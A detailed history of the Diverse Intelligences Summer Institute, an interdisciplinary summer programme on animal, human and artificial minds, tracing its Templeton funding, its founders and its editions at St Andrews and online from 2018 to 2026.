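# The Diverse Intelligences Summer Institute: its history since 2018

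## The founding and the 2018 pilot at St Andrews

The Diverse Intelligences Summer Institute (DISI) is a summer programme of about three weeks for early-career researchers and artists interested in animal, human and artificial minds. Participants hear lectures from invited researchers in fields that rarely interact, such as animal behaviour, philosophy and computer science, and then work in teams on their own projects. Erica Cartmill and Jacob Foster, then both at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), founded DISI and directed its first edition, a two-week pilot at the University of St Andrews in Scotland in the summer of 2018. The Templeton World Charity Foundation (TWCF), a grant-making charity in the Bahamas, paid for the pilot as part of the Diverse Intelligences initiative, a larger research funding programme.

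### The foundation and its initiative

The Templeton World Charity Foundation (TWCF) takes its name and much of its outlook from Sir John Templeton, an investor from Tennessee who lived in the Bahamas from 1965. In an interview for the foundation, its president, Andrew Serazin, described its field as "the big questions of purpose, meaning, and truth" and listed Diverse Intelligences among four priorities, another of which concerned Christians working in science. DISI's first funder was therefore openly interested in spiritual as well as scientific matters.

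TWCF and the John Templeton Foundation (JTF) are sister foundations that have separate leadership and make their own grants. Heather Templeton Dill, whom JTF introduces as its founder's granddaughter, has served as JTF's president. TWCF paid for DISI's early years, and a later JTF grant was for annual three-week institutes at St Andrews.

The Diverse Intelligences initiative dates from 2016, the year the Templeton World Charity Foundation hired Serazin. Pranab Das, a physicist at Elon University in North Carolina and the initiative's principal adviser, described its early history in the foundation's *What are Diverse Intelligences?*, an August 2020 interview on the podcast Stories of Impact. Serazin put together a team, and the theme came out of workshops the team held. The theme also drew on Sir John's writings, in which he had asked whether the world might contain many intelligences that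 nobody had yet taken the time to notice. To find people to fund, the foundation asked a couple of dozen scientists and philosophers to recommend candidates, then put the names through peer review. By the time of the interview, it had made about 75 grants.

The plural "Intelligences" in the name is deliberate. Das worried that people who define intelligence as problem solving soon come to mean the problems they themselves are good at, and he cited the IQ test as the best-known result. He preferred to think of intelligence as any successful way of apprehending the world, including the social world. His example was the bonobo, an ape that has built its social life on comforting others and is, by his account, the only great ape that does not murder. In Das's view, bonobos have solved a problem that humans have not, and no IQ test would measure that ability.

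None of this is a definition, and the people who run DISI have not tried to supply one. When asked for a working definition in 2020, Kensy Cooperrider, a cognitive scientist and DISI's associate director, said that any he offered "would always seem a little inadequate". He added that learning, adaptability and flexibility come up often in the community's conversations, but he would not tie the term to any of them. This allows the field to include bees, slime molds and committees of scientists, but makes it hard to say what would fall outside it.

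Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Diverse Intelligences* lists three goals for the initiative in place of a definition: to map the forms of intelligence found in nature, to nourish human intelligence (including its "social, moral, and spiritual" sides), and to encourage practical and positive uses of artificial intelligence. The foundation limited its work on the third goal. Das explained that it had decided early on not to "dive into the world of AI", because the large technology companies had far larger budgets.

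### The founders and their aims

Cartmill was an evolutionary anthropologist and developmental psychologist with a background in linguistics. She studied communication and cognition in apes and other animals. Foster was a computational sociologist who used mathematical models and large datasets to study social life. He had come to sociology from statistical physics and the study of complex networks.

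Foster's link to the foundation was Serazin, a close friend who had been a Rhodes Scholar with him at Oxford. In Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Diverse Intelligences Summer Institute*, a podcast interview from September 2020, Foster recalled that when Serazin became president, he asked people he knew what scientific themes TWCF might take up. Diverse intelligences quickly emerged as a promising one, which created a need for people who understood animal cognition, Cartmill's field. Foster argued for a summer institute from the first meeting. He thought that established scientists have the freedom to ask big questions but have often lost the habit, so a foundation that wanted to change a field over several generations should reach people before they lost it.

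By Foster's account, DISI began in the foundation's planning, among people who already knew one another, rather than as an outside bid in an open competition. This is fairly common in private philanthropy. However, Foster gave this account four years later, as a grantee on the funder's own podcast, and the foundation's public entry for the pilot grant does not describe how it reviewed the proposal.

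The founders' fullest statements of their aims also date from after the pilot. In the 2020 interview, Cartmill said DISI was meant to connect promising minds to new ideas and to one another, and to generate new ideas from that contact. She argued that graduate school trains most people in one discipline and one set of skills, which suits small advances within an established body of work but prepares them badly for anything that crosses fields. Foster said that academics gain by pretending to know more than they do, and that DISI was meant to be a protected place where participants could admit to being lost.

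Two years later, Cartmill described DISI as "a training in asking questions and collaborating interdisciplinarily", rather than in a particular method, technique or theory. Her description appears in Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Diverse Intelligences Summer Institute*, the notes to a Stories of Impact (2022) episode released on 6 September that year. In the same episode she spoke of "decentering the human". This means no longer treating human intelligence as the standard for all other kinds. It also means, and she stressed this more, no longer treating one particular kind of human as the standard for everyone else.

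An example Cartmill had given in 2020 illustrates the first move. Honeybees perform a "waggle dance" that tells their hivemates where to find food. She had often heard people say that if chimpanzees did the same, we would call it language. Because bees have bodies and brains so unlike ours, people use other words. They are judging the dance by how much the animal resembles humans, and hardly at all by what it can communicate.

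The directors did not entirely agree on how far researchers could study other minds without reference to themselves. Cartmill called much comparative research "inherently egotistical" because researchers study other species to understand themselves, and she welcomed an initiative that treated other minds as worth knowing for their own sake. Cooperrider doubted that anyone could leave the self out. He said that people watching a parrot or a dolphin are always comparing its behaviour with their own, implicitly or otherwise.

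### The 2018 pilot

Cartmill was telling colleagues about the institute by the end of 2017. In an email of 4 December, Cartmill (2017), in *A new interdisciplinary summer institute!*, described the plan to Luke Rendell, a biologist at St Andrews, and asked him to pass it on. The general call followed on 16 January 2018, when Meredith (2018), the programme's administrator, posted it with the American association of biological anthropologists. She also sent it to university departments, with flyers for the notice board. The two texts are nearly identical. Both invited graduate students and postdocs to "two weeks of transdisciplinary exploration" at St Andrews from 29 July to 12 August, with 40 to 45 fully funded places. (The home page of the participants' wiki, which the Diverse Intelligences Summer Institute set up before the event, has it ending on 11 August.)

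The organisers sorted participants and faculty roughly into three themes:

- **Recognizing intelligences** covered natural intelligences other than human ones. Amalia Bastos, a doctoral student at Auckland, worked on how dogs, New Caledonian crows and a New Zealand parrot, the kea, make sense of their surroundings.
- **Shaping human intelligences** dealt with the ways in which development, culture and technology form human abilities. Haleh Yazdi of the University of California San Diego compared how children in different societies come to their beliefs about sharing and fairness.
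- **Programming intelligences** took in artificial intelligence and the social and philosophical questions around it. Sara Mahmoud, from the University of Skövde in Sweden, was working on a car that would learn by "dreaming", that is, by simulating situations it had never met on the road.

These themes closely match TWCF's three goals. The clearest difference is in the second, where the foundation's goal includes moral and spiritual intelligence but the call lists only development, culture and technology. The third theme also gave artificial intelligence a larger place in the institute than one might expect from the foundation's caution about funding such work, though two weeks of lectures and discussion cost far less than a laboratory.

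Templeton World Charity Foundation funded the pilot with a single grant of $233,342. The *Diverse Intelligences Summer Institute* entry in its grants database lists the University of California as the recipient, Foster as project director, and a term of 1 April 2018 to 31 March 2019. Cartmill had been advertising funded places almost four months before the term began, so the foundation had presumably committed the money by then, but the entry includes neither the date of the decision nor a budget. The grant works out to just under $6,000 for each of the 39 people on the participants' wiki, including any staff and faculty costs it covered.

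That wiki is the best evidence of who the first participants were. The Diverse Intelligences Summer Institute filled it with short biographies before anyone travelled, so it records who was expected, and someone may have dropped out. Of the 39 people listed, 29 were at institutions in the United States, including nine at the University of California, which employed the founders. The other ten came from Europe, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. This was a narrow range of universities for a programme about the variety of minds, although several of those listed did their research far from home, for instance with foragers in the Republic of Congo or macaques in Kuala Lumpur.

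The group was much more mixed by discipline. Seven were sociologists, which is a lot for a meeting on cognition and is probably partly due to Foster. About as many studied the behaviour or thinking of living animals. The rest included linguists, philosophers, a neuroscientist working on smell, and an astrophysics student who measured where information is stored when an ant colony makes a decision. Most were doctoral students or postdocs, but Anna Corwin, an anthropologist who had studied prayer and ageing in a Catholic convent, was already an assistant professor. There were no artists-in-residence until the following year, when the organisers introduced that track.

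Before participants arrived, the organisers asked them what they could contribute to a group project and what project they would like to pursue. Corwin proposed comparing nuns, shamans and Buddhist monks to find out whether people who claim knowledge from a divine source share a recognisable form of intelligence. Eva Portelance, a linguist at Stanford, wanted to know what would count as communication in an artificial model of cognition, and whether it would require intention or some awareness of the world. Stephanie Ballard, who studied the ethics of artificial intelligence at the University of Washington, had noticed that several people were interested in fairness and bias, some in primates and some in machine learning, and thought this could become a project. Huamani Orrego, a student at the University of British Columbia, wrote that the biographies had plenty on human and animal minds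 "but nothing on the plant world". The wiki does not show which of these ideas became projects.

The timetable combined lectures with collaborative work under mentors and left time for a few local outings, according to *Diverse Intelligences Summer Institute*, a notice on the evolutionary biology website Extended Evolutionary Synthesis. Cartmill later explained that DISI holds a series of lectures early on to broaden each fellow's idea of what counts as an acceptable question about intelligence, after which the organisers let the fellows interact freely.

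Who gave the lectures in 2018 is much less clear. Cartmill wrote in December 2017 that she and Foster had already assembled "an outstanding international faculty", but neither her email nor the January call names any of its members. The Diverse Intelligences Summer Institute's *Faculty & Staff* page lists people from all the editions together, without dates. It includes Bastos, Corwin and two others from the 2018 participants' list, Christopher Krupenye and Rachna Reddy, so being listed there doesn't prove that someone taught at the pilot.

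Foster has described, without giving a date, a session that may have taken place in 2018. Elinor Ochs, a linguistic anthropologist at UCLA, lectured on narrative. David Krakauer, the president of the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre for complex systems, gave a technical talk on intelligence, evolution and learning. In the discussion afterwards, it turned out that models played a similar part in Krakauer's account of intelligence to the one stories played in Ochs's. Foster remembered hoping that everyone was paying attention, because seeing such parallels was the skill DISI wanted its fellows to learn.

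The grant entry and the call both name St Andrews as the venue, but neither gives a reason. The likeliest explanation is the university's strength in animal cognition. Fifteen people on DISI's faculty page are at St Andrews, more than at any other university, and eleven of those are in its School of Psychology and Neuroscience. But that list grew over years of meetings in the town, so the number of St Andrews faculty may be a result of the choice as much as a reason for it. Cartmill's email to Rendell reads like a note to an old acquaintance, so personal ties could have helped too. TWCF also held its first Diverse Intelligences Summit, a conference for its grantees, in 2018, according to Templeton World Charity Foundation's *What Happened at “the one meeting not to miss?”* (2023).

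The organisers wrote that "the first year was a great success" in their call for the next edition, which ECOM Research Group's *The Diverse Intelligences Summer Institute (DISI) 2019* reproduced. The call was advertising a second year, so it was unlikely to describe the first any other way. The foundation's entry for the pilot grant sets out the plans and lists no results.

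## Expansion in 2019 and the pandemic editions of 2020 and 2021

Soon after the pilot, the Templeton World Charity Foundation gave DISI a second grant, more than eleven times as large as the first. The grant was $2,660,958 and ran from 1 December 2018 to 30 November 2021, according to the foundation's *Building a Community of Practice in Diverse Intelligences*. The University of California again received the money, and Foster again directed the project. The plan was for three more summers at St Andrews, but only the first clearly took place there.

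### What the grant was for

Most of the plan concerned the institute itself. The foundation expected month-long editions, each with 40 academics and five "storytellers" (artists and writers who would communicate the field's themes through their own work). Lectures would alternate with discussions, and participants would develop projects across disciplines.

The grant also covered the Diverse Intelligences Summit, which would take up a few days of each institute. The foundation's grantees would report on their research on the first day, look for new collaborations on the second and work on explaining the field to the public on the third. Some grantees would also lecture at DISI and so meet the fellows.

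A third activity, the Synthesis Prizes, was meant to connect people across disciplines and generate new approaches. The grant entry does not include the number of prizes, their value or the eligibility rules.

The last activity was a "science of science" project, meaning research about research itself. The team would use computer-readable records of scientific activity to map the social structure and ideas of the disciplines within diverse intelligences, and to trace how these changed over time. This was close to Foster's speciality. He and Cartmill were working on a similar project by September 2020, when he described it in the interview in Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Transcript of the "Stories of Impact" podcast episode*. They were treating the science of diverse intelligences as a case of collective intelligence, in which a particular social organisation lets many people and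 machines do together what none could do alone.

The project also had a qualitative side, and it would explore the effects of the foundation's funding. Separately, the directors were to measure each year whether DISI had changed participants' concepts of intelligence and led to new collaborations. Both the directors and the grantee running the project were well placed to collect the evidence, but they had an obvious interest in the results, because the directors would be judging their own programme and the grantee would be using the foundation's money to judge the foundation's grants.

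The table compares the plan for the institute with the three editions. People were counted from the names on DISI's participant wikis.

| | Plan | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | One month | Three weeks | Three weeks (as announced) | 20 days, plus a later showcase |
| Place | St Andrews | St Andrews | St Andrews (as announced) | Online |
| Fellows | 40 | 53 | 33 | 42 |
| Storytellers | 5 | 7 | 8 | 11 |
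| Fellows at US institutions | No target | 33 | 18 | 21 |

### 2019: a longer and larger institute

The second edition ran from 30 June to 20 July 2019, a week longer than the pilot but shorter than the month described in the grant. According to the call reproduced by ECOM Research Group, there would be more participants, the faculty would cover a broader range of topics, and alumni could return. At least four of the 2018 participants did, including Amalia Bastos, who studied kea at Auckland, and Hamza Giaffar, a neuroscientist who studied smell at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York State.

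The group was also less American. About three-quarters of the people on the 2018 list were at institutions in the United States, compared with a little over three-fifths of the fellows in 2019. Three of the 2019 fellows were at African institutions, while the pilot had none. Vukosi Marivate held a chair in data science at the University of Pretoria and helped organise the Deep Learning Indaba, the continent's largest machine learning workshop. Wondimagegnhue Tsegaye, a master's student in Addis Ababa, was looking for ways to make computers learn the structure of words in languages where a single word can contain a lot of grammar. Akankwasa John Walter monitored the health of wild chimpanzees at the Budongo field station in Uganda and wanted to reduce conflict between the animals and people living nearby.

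Claudia Zeiträg of Lund University in Sweden was studying birds and crocodilians to work out how extinct dinosaurs might have thought. At DISI, she and Gabriella Smith, a master's student from Hunter College in New York who worked with parrots, came up with an experiment to test whether human infants would cooperate spontaneously with another child, an adult, an animal and a robot. Robert Long, a philosophy student at New York University, wanted to know whether one definition of intelligence could work for all the fields that study it.

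Some biographies on the 2019 wiki were written after the institute had begun, which makes the 2019 list a better record of attendance than the 2018 one. Wiktor Rorot, a student from Warsaw, wrote that talking to people from other fields had "been great so far".

The following year's wiki shows some of what fellows did next. Judit Mokos, a Hungarian biologist who studied cooperation, had used her time at DISI in 2019 to study how question-and-answer sessions work. This grew into a somewhat larger project on how to encourage women and young researchers to ask questions in them. Smith was studying "contrafreeloading", an animal's choice to work for food it could have for free, in African grey parrots. DISI had inspired her to plan a comparison with kea at Auckland. Bastos was probably the connection, although Smith does not name her. Both accounts describe specific work that came out of a few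 weeks in Scotland, but they appear in the institute's 2020 list, where former participants were introducing themselves to a new group and were less likely to mention failures.

### The storytellers

The new track began in 2019 as a way to host artists-in-residence. In the grant entry, the storytellers' job was to communicate the field's themes. DISI describes their role more ambitiously, saying that the study of intelligence needs new stories as well as new findings and asking for people who can "provoke, challenge, and startle us".

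The Diverse Intelligences Summer Institute had seven storytellers on its first list. Laura Sydell had reported on digital culture for the American broadcaster NPR for 16 years. She was researching a book on how artists and criminals use new technologies, an idea that came from a remark by the novelist William Gibson. Abeer Hoque, a writer and photographer, had spent nine years on a novel about memory loss and wanted to know what makes someone a person, if not memory alone. The other five all had some scientific training. Taylor Beck, an essayist and schoolteacher, had worked in laboratories that used machine learning to decode memories and dreams from brain scans. I-Han Teng was a filmmaker with a master's degree in psychology.

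Oscar Sharp, a filmmaker who sometimes works from scripts written by machines, was at DISI in 2019 too. He was surprised that the people there had no agreed definition of intelligence, and he set out to write one. In the version he posted for 2020, on DISI's *Storytellers*, living things carry compressed models of what their surroundings allow them to do, and they behave in ways that preserve those models. Intelligence is any measure of how well the models work, such as their speed, scope or reliability. By this definition, a tree that finds sunlight and a nation that gets through a drought both have some intelligence.

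Sharp knew how "hubristic and wildly crackpot" this might sound from someone outside academia. He was in the early stages of writing a paper with a co-author. His definition is more specific than anything the directors had offered, but it covers almost every living thing.

### 2020: an edition of uncertain form

The call for the third edition went out before the pandemic disrupted plans. OMCAN's *Diverse Intelligences Summer Institute 2020*, a notice on a University of Oxford website, lists the venue as St Andrews and the dates as 28 June to 18 July. Review of applications was to begin on 1 March, weeks before most international travel stopped.

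DISI still put together a group. Its 2020 wiki lists 33 fellows and eight storytellers, and some of the entries were clearly written after the outbreak. Mokos, back for a second year, had helped build a website explaining Covid-19 to the Hungarian public. The list also included Mutale Julius Caesar, who followed mountain gorillas every day in Bwindi, Uganda, and McArthur Mingon, who was studying thought and feeling in the haka, a Maori ritual dance. Melanie Challenger, a writer on the storyteller track, wanted to create a virtual reality theatre piece about animal minds.

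The wiki gives no venue, dates or format for the 2020 edition. DISI probably did not simply postpone it to 2021, since most of the 2020 group should then appear on the 2021 list. Only one of the 21 fellows who were new in 2020 is on that list, the developmental scientist Cristina-Ioana Galusca, and it describes her as an alum. It also describes V. Bleu Knight, a neuroscientist turned consultant, as an alum of both 2018 and 2020.

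The number of alumni also suggests that the organisers counted everyone who joined in 2020 as having taken part in an edition. DISI reported more than 120 alumni in its call for 2021. The 2018 and 2019 lists together name about 95 different people, and the newcomers of 2020 bring the total to about 121. Stories of Impact's *A School Where Every Kind of Mind Belongs* (2022) also describes the community as meeting "every summer for the last five years", which is correct only if 2020 is one of the five, though this is promotional copy for a podcast and may be imprecise.

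The 2020 institute probably met online, given the state of travel that summer and the format DISI chose for the next year. It may also have been scaled down. Fifteen of the 41 people on the 2020 lists were alumni, a much higher proportion than in 2019. In September 2020, Foster said that DISI had held its first event for alumni of more than one cohort "this year", when people from the two previous schools met to talk. He may have meant part of the 2020 institute or a separate reunion.

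Sydell, one of the storytellers, had returned with a timely plan to compare how humans and other species communicate, and so work out what people lose when they do it electronically.

### 2021: the institute online

By the spring of 2021, the organisers were planning for a virtual institute from the start. AAPA's *Funded Summer Fellowship*, a notice from the American association of biological anthropologists, carried their call, which set the dates as 27 June to 16 July. Fellows and storytellers would attend lectures, social events and salons, meet the faculty and work together on their own projects, which they would present at a showcase on 24 July. The call gives no reason for the week's gap, but teams could have used it to finish their projects. Including the showcase, the online edition lasted four weeks, closer to the grant's "month-long" plan than the three weeks at St Andrews.

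Everyone admitted would still receive funding to participate, even though nobody had to travel. Alumni would have lifetime access to DISI's resources, including funding opportunities for later projects, which gave people who had never met in person a practical reason to keep working together.

The 42 fellows' interests were as varied as those of any earlier group. Dominic Sivitilli, of the University of Washington, studied how octopuses control their arms, which contain most of their nervous system. He wanted to build an interface that would translate one species' behaviour into a form another could interpret. Marius Dorobantu, a theologian in Amsterdam, thought that religious imagination might help the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, which he considered too focused on aliens resembling humans or animals. Joshua Tan, a computer scientist at Oxford, proposed a paper matching the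 ways societies make decisions, such as capitalism, with equivalent mechanisms in machine learning.

Artificial intelligence also came up in proposals from people who had worked on building it. Richard Ngo, a philosophy student at Cambridge, had been a research engineer at DeepMind, where he worked on training systems to follow human preferences. He wanted to ask how far current machine learning was "behaviorist", meaning concerned with outward behaviour rather than what goes on inside a mind. He also suggested a project on Moravec's paradox, the observation that it has often been easier to make machines reason or play chess than to make them see and move as well as a small child.

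Kayden Stockwell, a fellow and psychology student at the University of Virginia who worked with autistic people, watched DISI's introductory lecture on animal minds online. Researchers misjudge animals when they rely on tests designed around human abilities, and Stockwell argued that psychologists make a similar mistake with autistic people when their tests suit only the majority. Stockwell added that this did not equate the two groups. Cartmill later made much the same point about "decentering" one particular kind of human.

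The eleven storytellers included an opera singer who improvised with recordings of whales and birds, a weaver from Vermont, and a reporter who wrote on psychology and artificial intelligence. One storyteller, a doctoral student at St Andrews who studied humpback whale song, hoped to compose a piece of music about diverse intelligences with an accompanying short story. A later storyteller page of the Diverse Intelligences Summer Institute lists the project as in progress.

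It is harder to tell how the online format affected the experience. DISI had strongly emphasized informal contact, and Mokos's motto in 2020 was that great ideas come from the table where people have a drink together, not the one where they work. When Rafa Kern, a Stanford student of religious practice, introduced himself as a first-time fellow, he regretted that in 2021 the fellows would not be meeting over "vegan haggis and beers", but he expected to have a good time anyway.

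The pandemic also limited the research that teams could do. Stockwell suggested that teams design experiments to run once they could collect data in person. Laurie Bayet of American University in Washington, who studied how infants understand facial expressions, thought a team could pilot a study on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks, and apply for money to work with infants and animals later.

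About half of the 2021 fellows were at institutions in the United States, a lower share than in 2019. The online format could have reached people who were unable to spend three weeks in Scotland, but it may have had little to do with the drop, because the share had been falling since the pilot and was only slightly higher in 2020 than in 2021.

### The Many Minds podcast

DISI's podcast, Many Minds, began on 15 February 2020, shortly before the pandemic reached most of the institute's participants' countries, so it was not a substitute for the cancelled summer in Scotland. Many Minds (2020) introduced the podcast, hosted by Cooperrider, as a show about "the curious ways that mind manifests" in humans, animals and machines. The first full episode, on 26 February, featured Andrew Barron of Macquarie University in Sydney, who studies honeybee brains and whose work Cartmill would soon name as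 one of the surprises of the whole initiative.

The podcast's credits acknowledge a grant from the foundation to UCLA, although the podcast was not among the four activities in the grant entry. It gave the institute a public audience that a few weeks of lectures for about 50 people could not. It also gave work to former participants. Later credits of Many Minds list Urte Laukaityte as assistant producer. She was a philosophy student at Berkeley and a 2021 fellow who already wrote for general readers. An earlier assistant producer, Cecilia Padilla, seems to be the anthropologist Cecilia Padilla Iglesias, a fellow in 2020. The show continued for years after the grant ended. Podstatus' *Many Minds* (2026), a podcast directory entry, lists 163 episodes, the latest from May 2026.

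## Back to St Andrews, then to New York State, 2022 to 2026

DISI met in St Andrews again in the summer of 2022, probably for the first time since 2019. It stayed there for four summers and then announced a move to New York State. In the same period its directors changed universities, and its main funder changed from the Templeton World Charity Foundation (TWCF) to the John Templeton Foundation (JTF).

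| | Dates | Place | Annual focus | Diverse Intelligences Summit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | August (exact dates unclear) | St Andrews | None | Unclear |
| 2023 | 25 June to 15 July | St Andrews | None | Directly afterwards |
| 2024 | 30 June to 20 July | St Andrews | Formal foundations of intelligence | Unclear |
| 2025 | 6 to 27 July | St Andrews | AI and the natural world | 18 to 20 July, during DISI |
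| 2026 | 21 June to 11 July (as announced) | Hobart and William Smith Colleges, New York State | Unclear | Unclear |

### 2022: back in person

The best evidence for where and when the 2022 edition took place comes from the two hosts of Weird Studies, a podcast about art and philosophy. They flew to Britain in August to attend DISI at St Andrews and an arts festival in Oxfordshire, and recorded two live shows on the trip. They discussed it in Weird Studies' *Holiday Memories* (2022), an episode released on 7 September, along with non-human intelligences, the "elusive ideal" of working across disciplines, and the writer Hakim Bey's "temporary autonomous zone", a short-lived space outside ordinary authority. The episode notes also list the neuroscientist John Krakauer and a database of ape gestures used by the primatologist Cat Hobaiter, so the hosts may have met both at St Andrews.

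August was unusually late. The pilot had also run into that month, but every other edition with known dates ended in July. The length was probably the usual three weeks. Templeton World Charity Foundation described DISI as a three-week programme in *Diverse Intelligences Summer Institute with Dr. Andrew Serazin, Dr. Erica Cartmill*, its notes to a September 2022 podcast episode.

The Diverse Intelligences Summer Institute listed twelve storytellers for 2022, the most so far, but only three filled in their entries on the participants' wiki. Brenda de Groot of Leiden University, a primatologist and illustrator, had been a fellow in 2021 and returned on the creative track. She wanted to write a paper defending sentientism, the view that a being deserves moral consideration if it can feel, whatever its species. She believed nobody had published a paper explicitly calling for it as a foundation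 for morality, and she hoped to recruit well-known scholars as co-authors. She also planned to illustrate the *Umwelt*, the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's term for the world as a particular animal perceives it.

Sara Niksic, the whale-song researcher, was still working on the piece of music she had planned in 2021, and she asked the others for recordings of any species. To appear in the accompanying story, they could send her one short question about the most intriguing topic in their work. The third, Alex Wolf, had designed a "pattern alphabet" of natural forms, such as spirals and branches, to teach young children spatial reasoning. She hoped to meet someone at DISI who knew a sign language and could help her find a hand gesture for each pattern.

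It is not clear who paid for this edition. The Templeton World Charity Foundation's large 2018 grant was due to end in November 2021, but the foundation still called DISI its own programme in September 2022. It may have extended the grant. The 2021 edition was online, so it had no travel or lodging costs and probably left some money unspent.

### 2023: a longer Summit

Favour Borokini, a doctoral student who attended, wrote in *Diverse Intelligences Summer Institute 2023 Reflective Report* that the "6th annual" institute ran from 25 June to 15 July 2023. That count includes 2020.

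The main change in 2023 was that the Diverse Intelligences Summit started immediately after DISI, and the organisers invited DISI's participants to stay for all of it. The Summit's *Arrival Info* offered housing in a university hall from 16 July, the day after DISI ended. In earlier years, Cartmill told the Templeton World Charity Foundation, the two events had overlapped for one day of shared sessions. The Summit had begun as a meeting for the foundation's grantees, and Cartmill and Foster had run it since 2019.

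The new arrangement gave fellows several days with established researchers but required a longer stay. It also suited the organisers' aims for the four-day Summit. In their welcome, they said they had scheduled longer talks than before so that people could present their work in more depth (Diverse Intelligences Summit, 2023). They had also asked the existing community to nominate newcomers. They called the meeting "a pivotal moment" and scheduled working groups and panels on how the community could grow and find new partners.

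One of the longer projects on show came from Andrew Barron, the honeybee researcher who had been the podcast's first full guest, and the philosophers Marta Halina and Colin Klein. They argued that a series of major transitions explains the evolution of cognition better than the common picture of a gradual rise in complexity. At each transition, the way information flows through a system changes, which makes new abilities possible. Because the theory is about the flow of information rather than any particular kind of brain, researchers could in principle use it to compare distantly related animals, as well as robots and AI systems.

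Their grant was one of four from TWCF for general frameworks for studying intelligence. The initiative still had no agreed definition of intelligence, but it was now funding work on theories of it. Dora Biro, of the University of Rochester, was asking whether a group such as a school of fish could reach rational outcomes that no single fish could. Tom Griffiths, a psychologist and computer scientist at Princeton, was looking for a mathematical explanation of why nature contains so many kinds of intelligence. Foster led the fourth project, which treated intelligence as a property of how the parts of a complex system work together to solve problems.

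Cartmill said that the overlap between DISI and the Summit had led to collaborations and job offers. Brie Linkenhoker, a former neuroscientist who helped the organisers publicise the work, gave the example of several Summit participants who were applying for a European Union grant to study creativity in many species and in AI. They planned to start without a definition of creativity, as the initiative had done with intelligence. Both women helped run the meeting and were speaking to its funder.

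### 2024 and 2025: Indiana and the annual focus

By February 2024, both directors had left UCLA for Indiana University. A TWCF article of 14 September 2023 still listed them at UCLA, and the call for participants of 8 February 2024 listed their new positions (Diverse Intelligences Summer Institute, 2024). The September article was about a July event and could have used old job titles, so they may have moved slightly before it was published.

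At Indiana, Cartmill became a professor of cognitive science, anthropology and animal behaviour, and Foster, previously a professor of sociology, became a professor of cognitive science and informatics. They had worked in different departments at UCLA but now had cognitive science in common. They also came to run a Program for Advanced Research in Diverse Intelligences, part of the university's Center for Possible Minds, which gave them a base for the subject outside the three-week summer institute. Neither has said publicly whether the move was connected to DISI. St Andrews remained the venue for the next two editions.

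The 2024 edition ran from 30 June to 20 July and was the first with an annual focus. DISI kept the pilot's three themes, but each year it would now also invite additional faculty on one topic and set up a working group for it. The first topic was "Formal Foundations of Intelligence", meaning mathematical, computational and philosophical work on what biological and artificial intelligence fundamentally have in common. This was close to the framework projects that Foster and Griffiths had been leading.

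The focus was a limited change. The organisers told applicants not to be put off by it and said that most participants would have no connection with it. In a working group on one topic, a few specialists could have enough shared knowledge to get further in three weeks than a group starting from nothing, while everyone else carried on as before.

The pilot had offered fully funded places, but in 2024 DISI covered lodging and most meals and asked participants to seek travel money from their universities or employers. It offered a limited number of travel scholarships to others. The change was probably hardest on people from distant or poorly funded institutions, whom DISI had begun to reach in 2019.

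The 2025 edition took place from 6 to 27 July, although one copy of the call has "DISI 2024" above these dates, evidently left over from the year before. The focus was "AI and the Natural World", which DISI said covered both how AI can help people understand animals, plants and ecosystems and how living things can inspire new directions for AI. This topic drew on what DISI's biologists already knew about living things, so it avoided the competition with technology companies that had worried TWCF.

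The Summit had also changed hands. Its host in 2025 was the Global Research Centre for Diverse Intelligences (GRCDI), which Josep Call and Amanda Seed lead in the School of Psychology and Neuroscience at St Andrews. The meeting lasted from 18 to 20 July, so it fell in the middle of DISI rather than after it. Global Research Centre for Diverse Intelligences' *Diverse Intelligences Summit 2025* (2025) lists four plenary talks:

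- Alice Auersperg, of the University of Veterinary Medicine in Vienna, spoke on how Goffin's cockatoos make and use tools.
- Meghan Barrett, of Indiana University, discussed whether insects might be sentient and what that would mean for how people treat them.
- Gabriel Ramos-Fernández, of the National Autonomous University of Mexico, presented models and observations of collective intelligence, in which members of a group process different information that fits together.
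- Murray Shanahan, of Imperial College London, asked what sort of thing a large language model is.

The Summit also included symposia on large collaborations such as ManyPrimates and ManyBabies, in which laboratories work together on questions too big for any one of them. Roundtables covered testing artificial and natural intelligence, support for early-career researchers, and public outreach. By then the Summit looked much more like an ordinary academic conference than a gathering of one foundation's grantees.

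### The change of funders

The Templeton World Charity Foundation (TWCF) was by then preparing to leave the field. According to its *Diverse Intelligences Research Hub Application Guidance Document*, the initiative had been its largest investment in any single area and had made more than 100 grants. Pranab Das directed the initiative from 2017 to 2022. In October 2025 the foundation announced that the decade-long initiative was nearing its end and that it would fund three research hubs to keep the community going. Virginia Cooper, one of the foundation's advisers, hoped the field would become more than "a small group of TWCF-funded grantees".

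The three hubs together received nearly $2.8 million, according to Templeton World Charity Foundation's *TWCF Launches Three Global Diverse Intelligences Research Hubs* (2025). That is only slightly more than the foundation gave DISI alone in 2018.

Barron directs the hub at Macquarie University in Sydney, which planned to study how minds and cultures interact, how groups and institutions make decisions, and what allows human intelligence to flourish. It also planned short fellowships and workshops, particularly for researchers returning from career breaks. Griffiths leads the Princeton hub with Tania Lombrozo and Sarah-Jane Leslie. One of its questions is why people can learn so much from so little compared with AI systems. The Princeton researchers also planned to adapt methods from psychology to test machines, and to classify kinds of understanding, such as linguistic, aesthetic and causal.

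GRCDI is the third hub and works with the directors' centre at Indiana. The University of St Andrews' *Funding success for the Global Centre for Diverse Intelligences* (2025) reported in September that GRCDI had received $1.19 million. Call and Seed planned to study plants and swarms, creativity in animals and machines, and how biological learning might inform work on artificial general intelligence. They also promised exhibits with Edinburgh Zoo and a summer school for high school students in 2026.

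The hub leaders were mostly familiar figures. Barron had long been connected with DISI and the Summit, and Seed and Griffiths had both appeared in Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Diverse Intelligences Summer Institute with Dr. Amanda Seed, Dr. Cat Hobaiter* (2022), a podcast episode about the institute's community. TWCF was entrusting the field to researchers it had already funded, which made continuity likely but did less to bring in the outsiders Cooper hoped for.

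GRCDI planned to host a Summit and DISI, which the Indiana team would organise, but the hub money could not have replaced the old DISI grants. GRCDI intended to spend half of it on seed grants for early-career researchers and new partnerships. That left about $600,000 for its other plans, including its share of the cost of postdoctoral fellowships with Indiana. The two-week pilot alone had cost more than a third of that amount.

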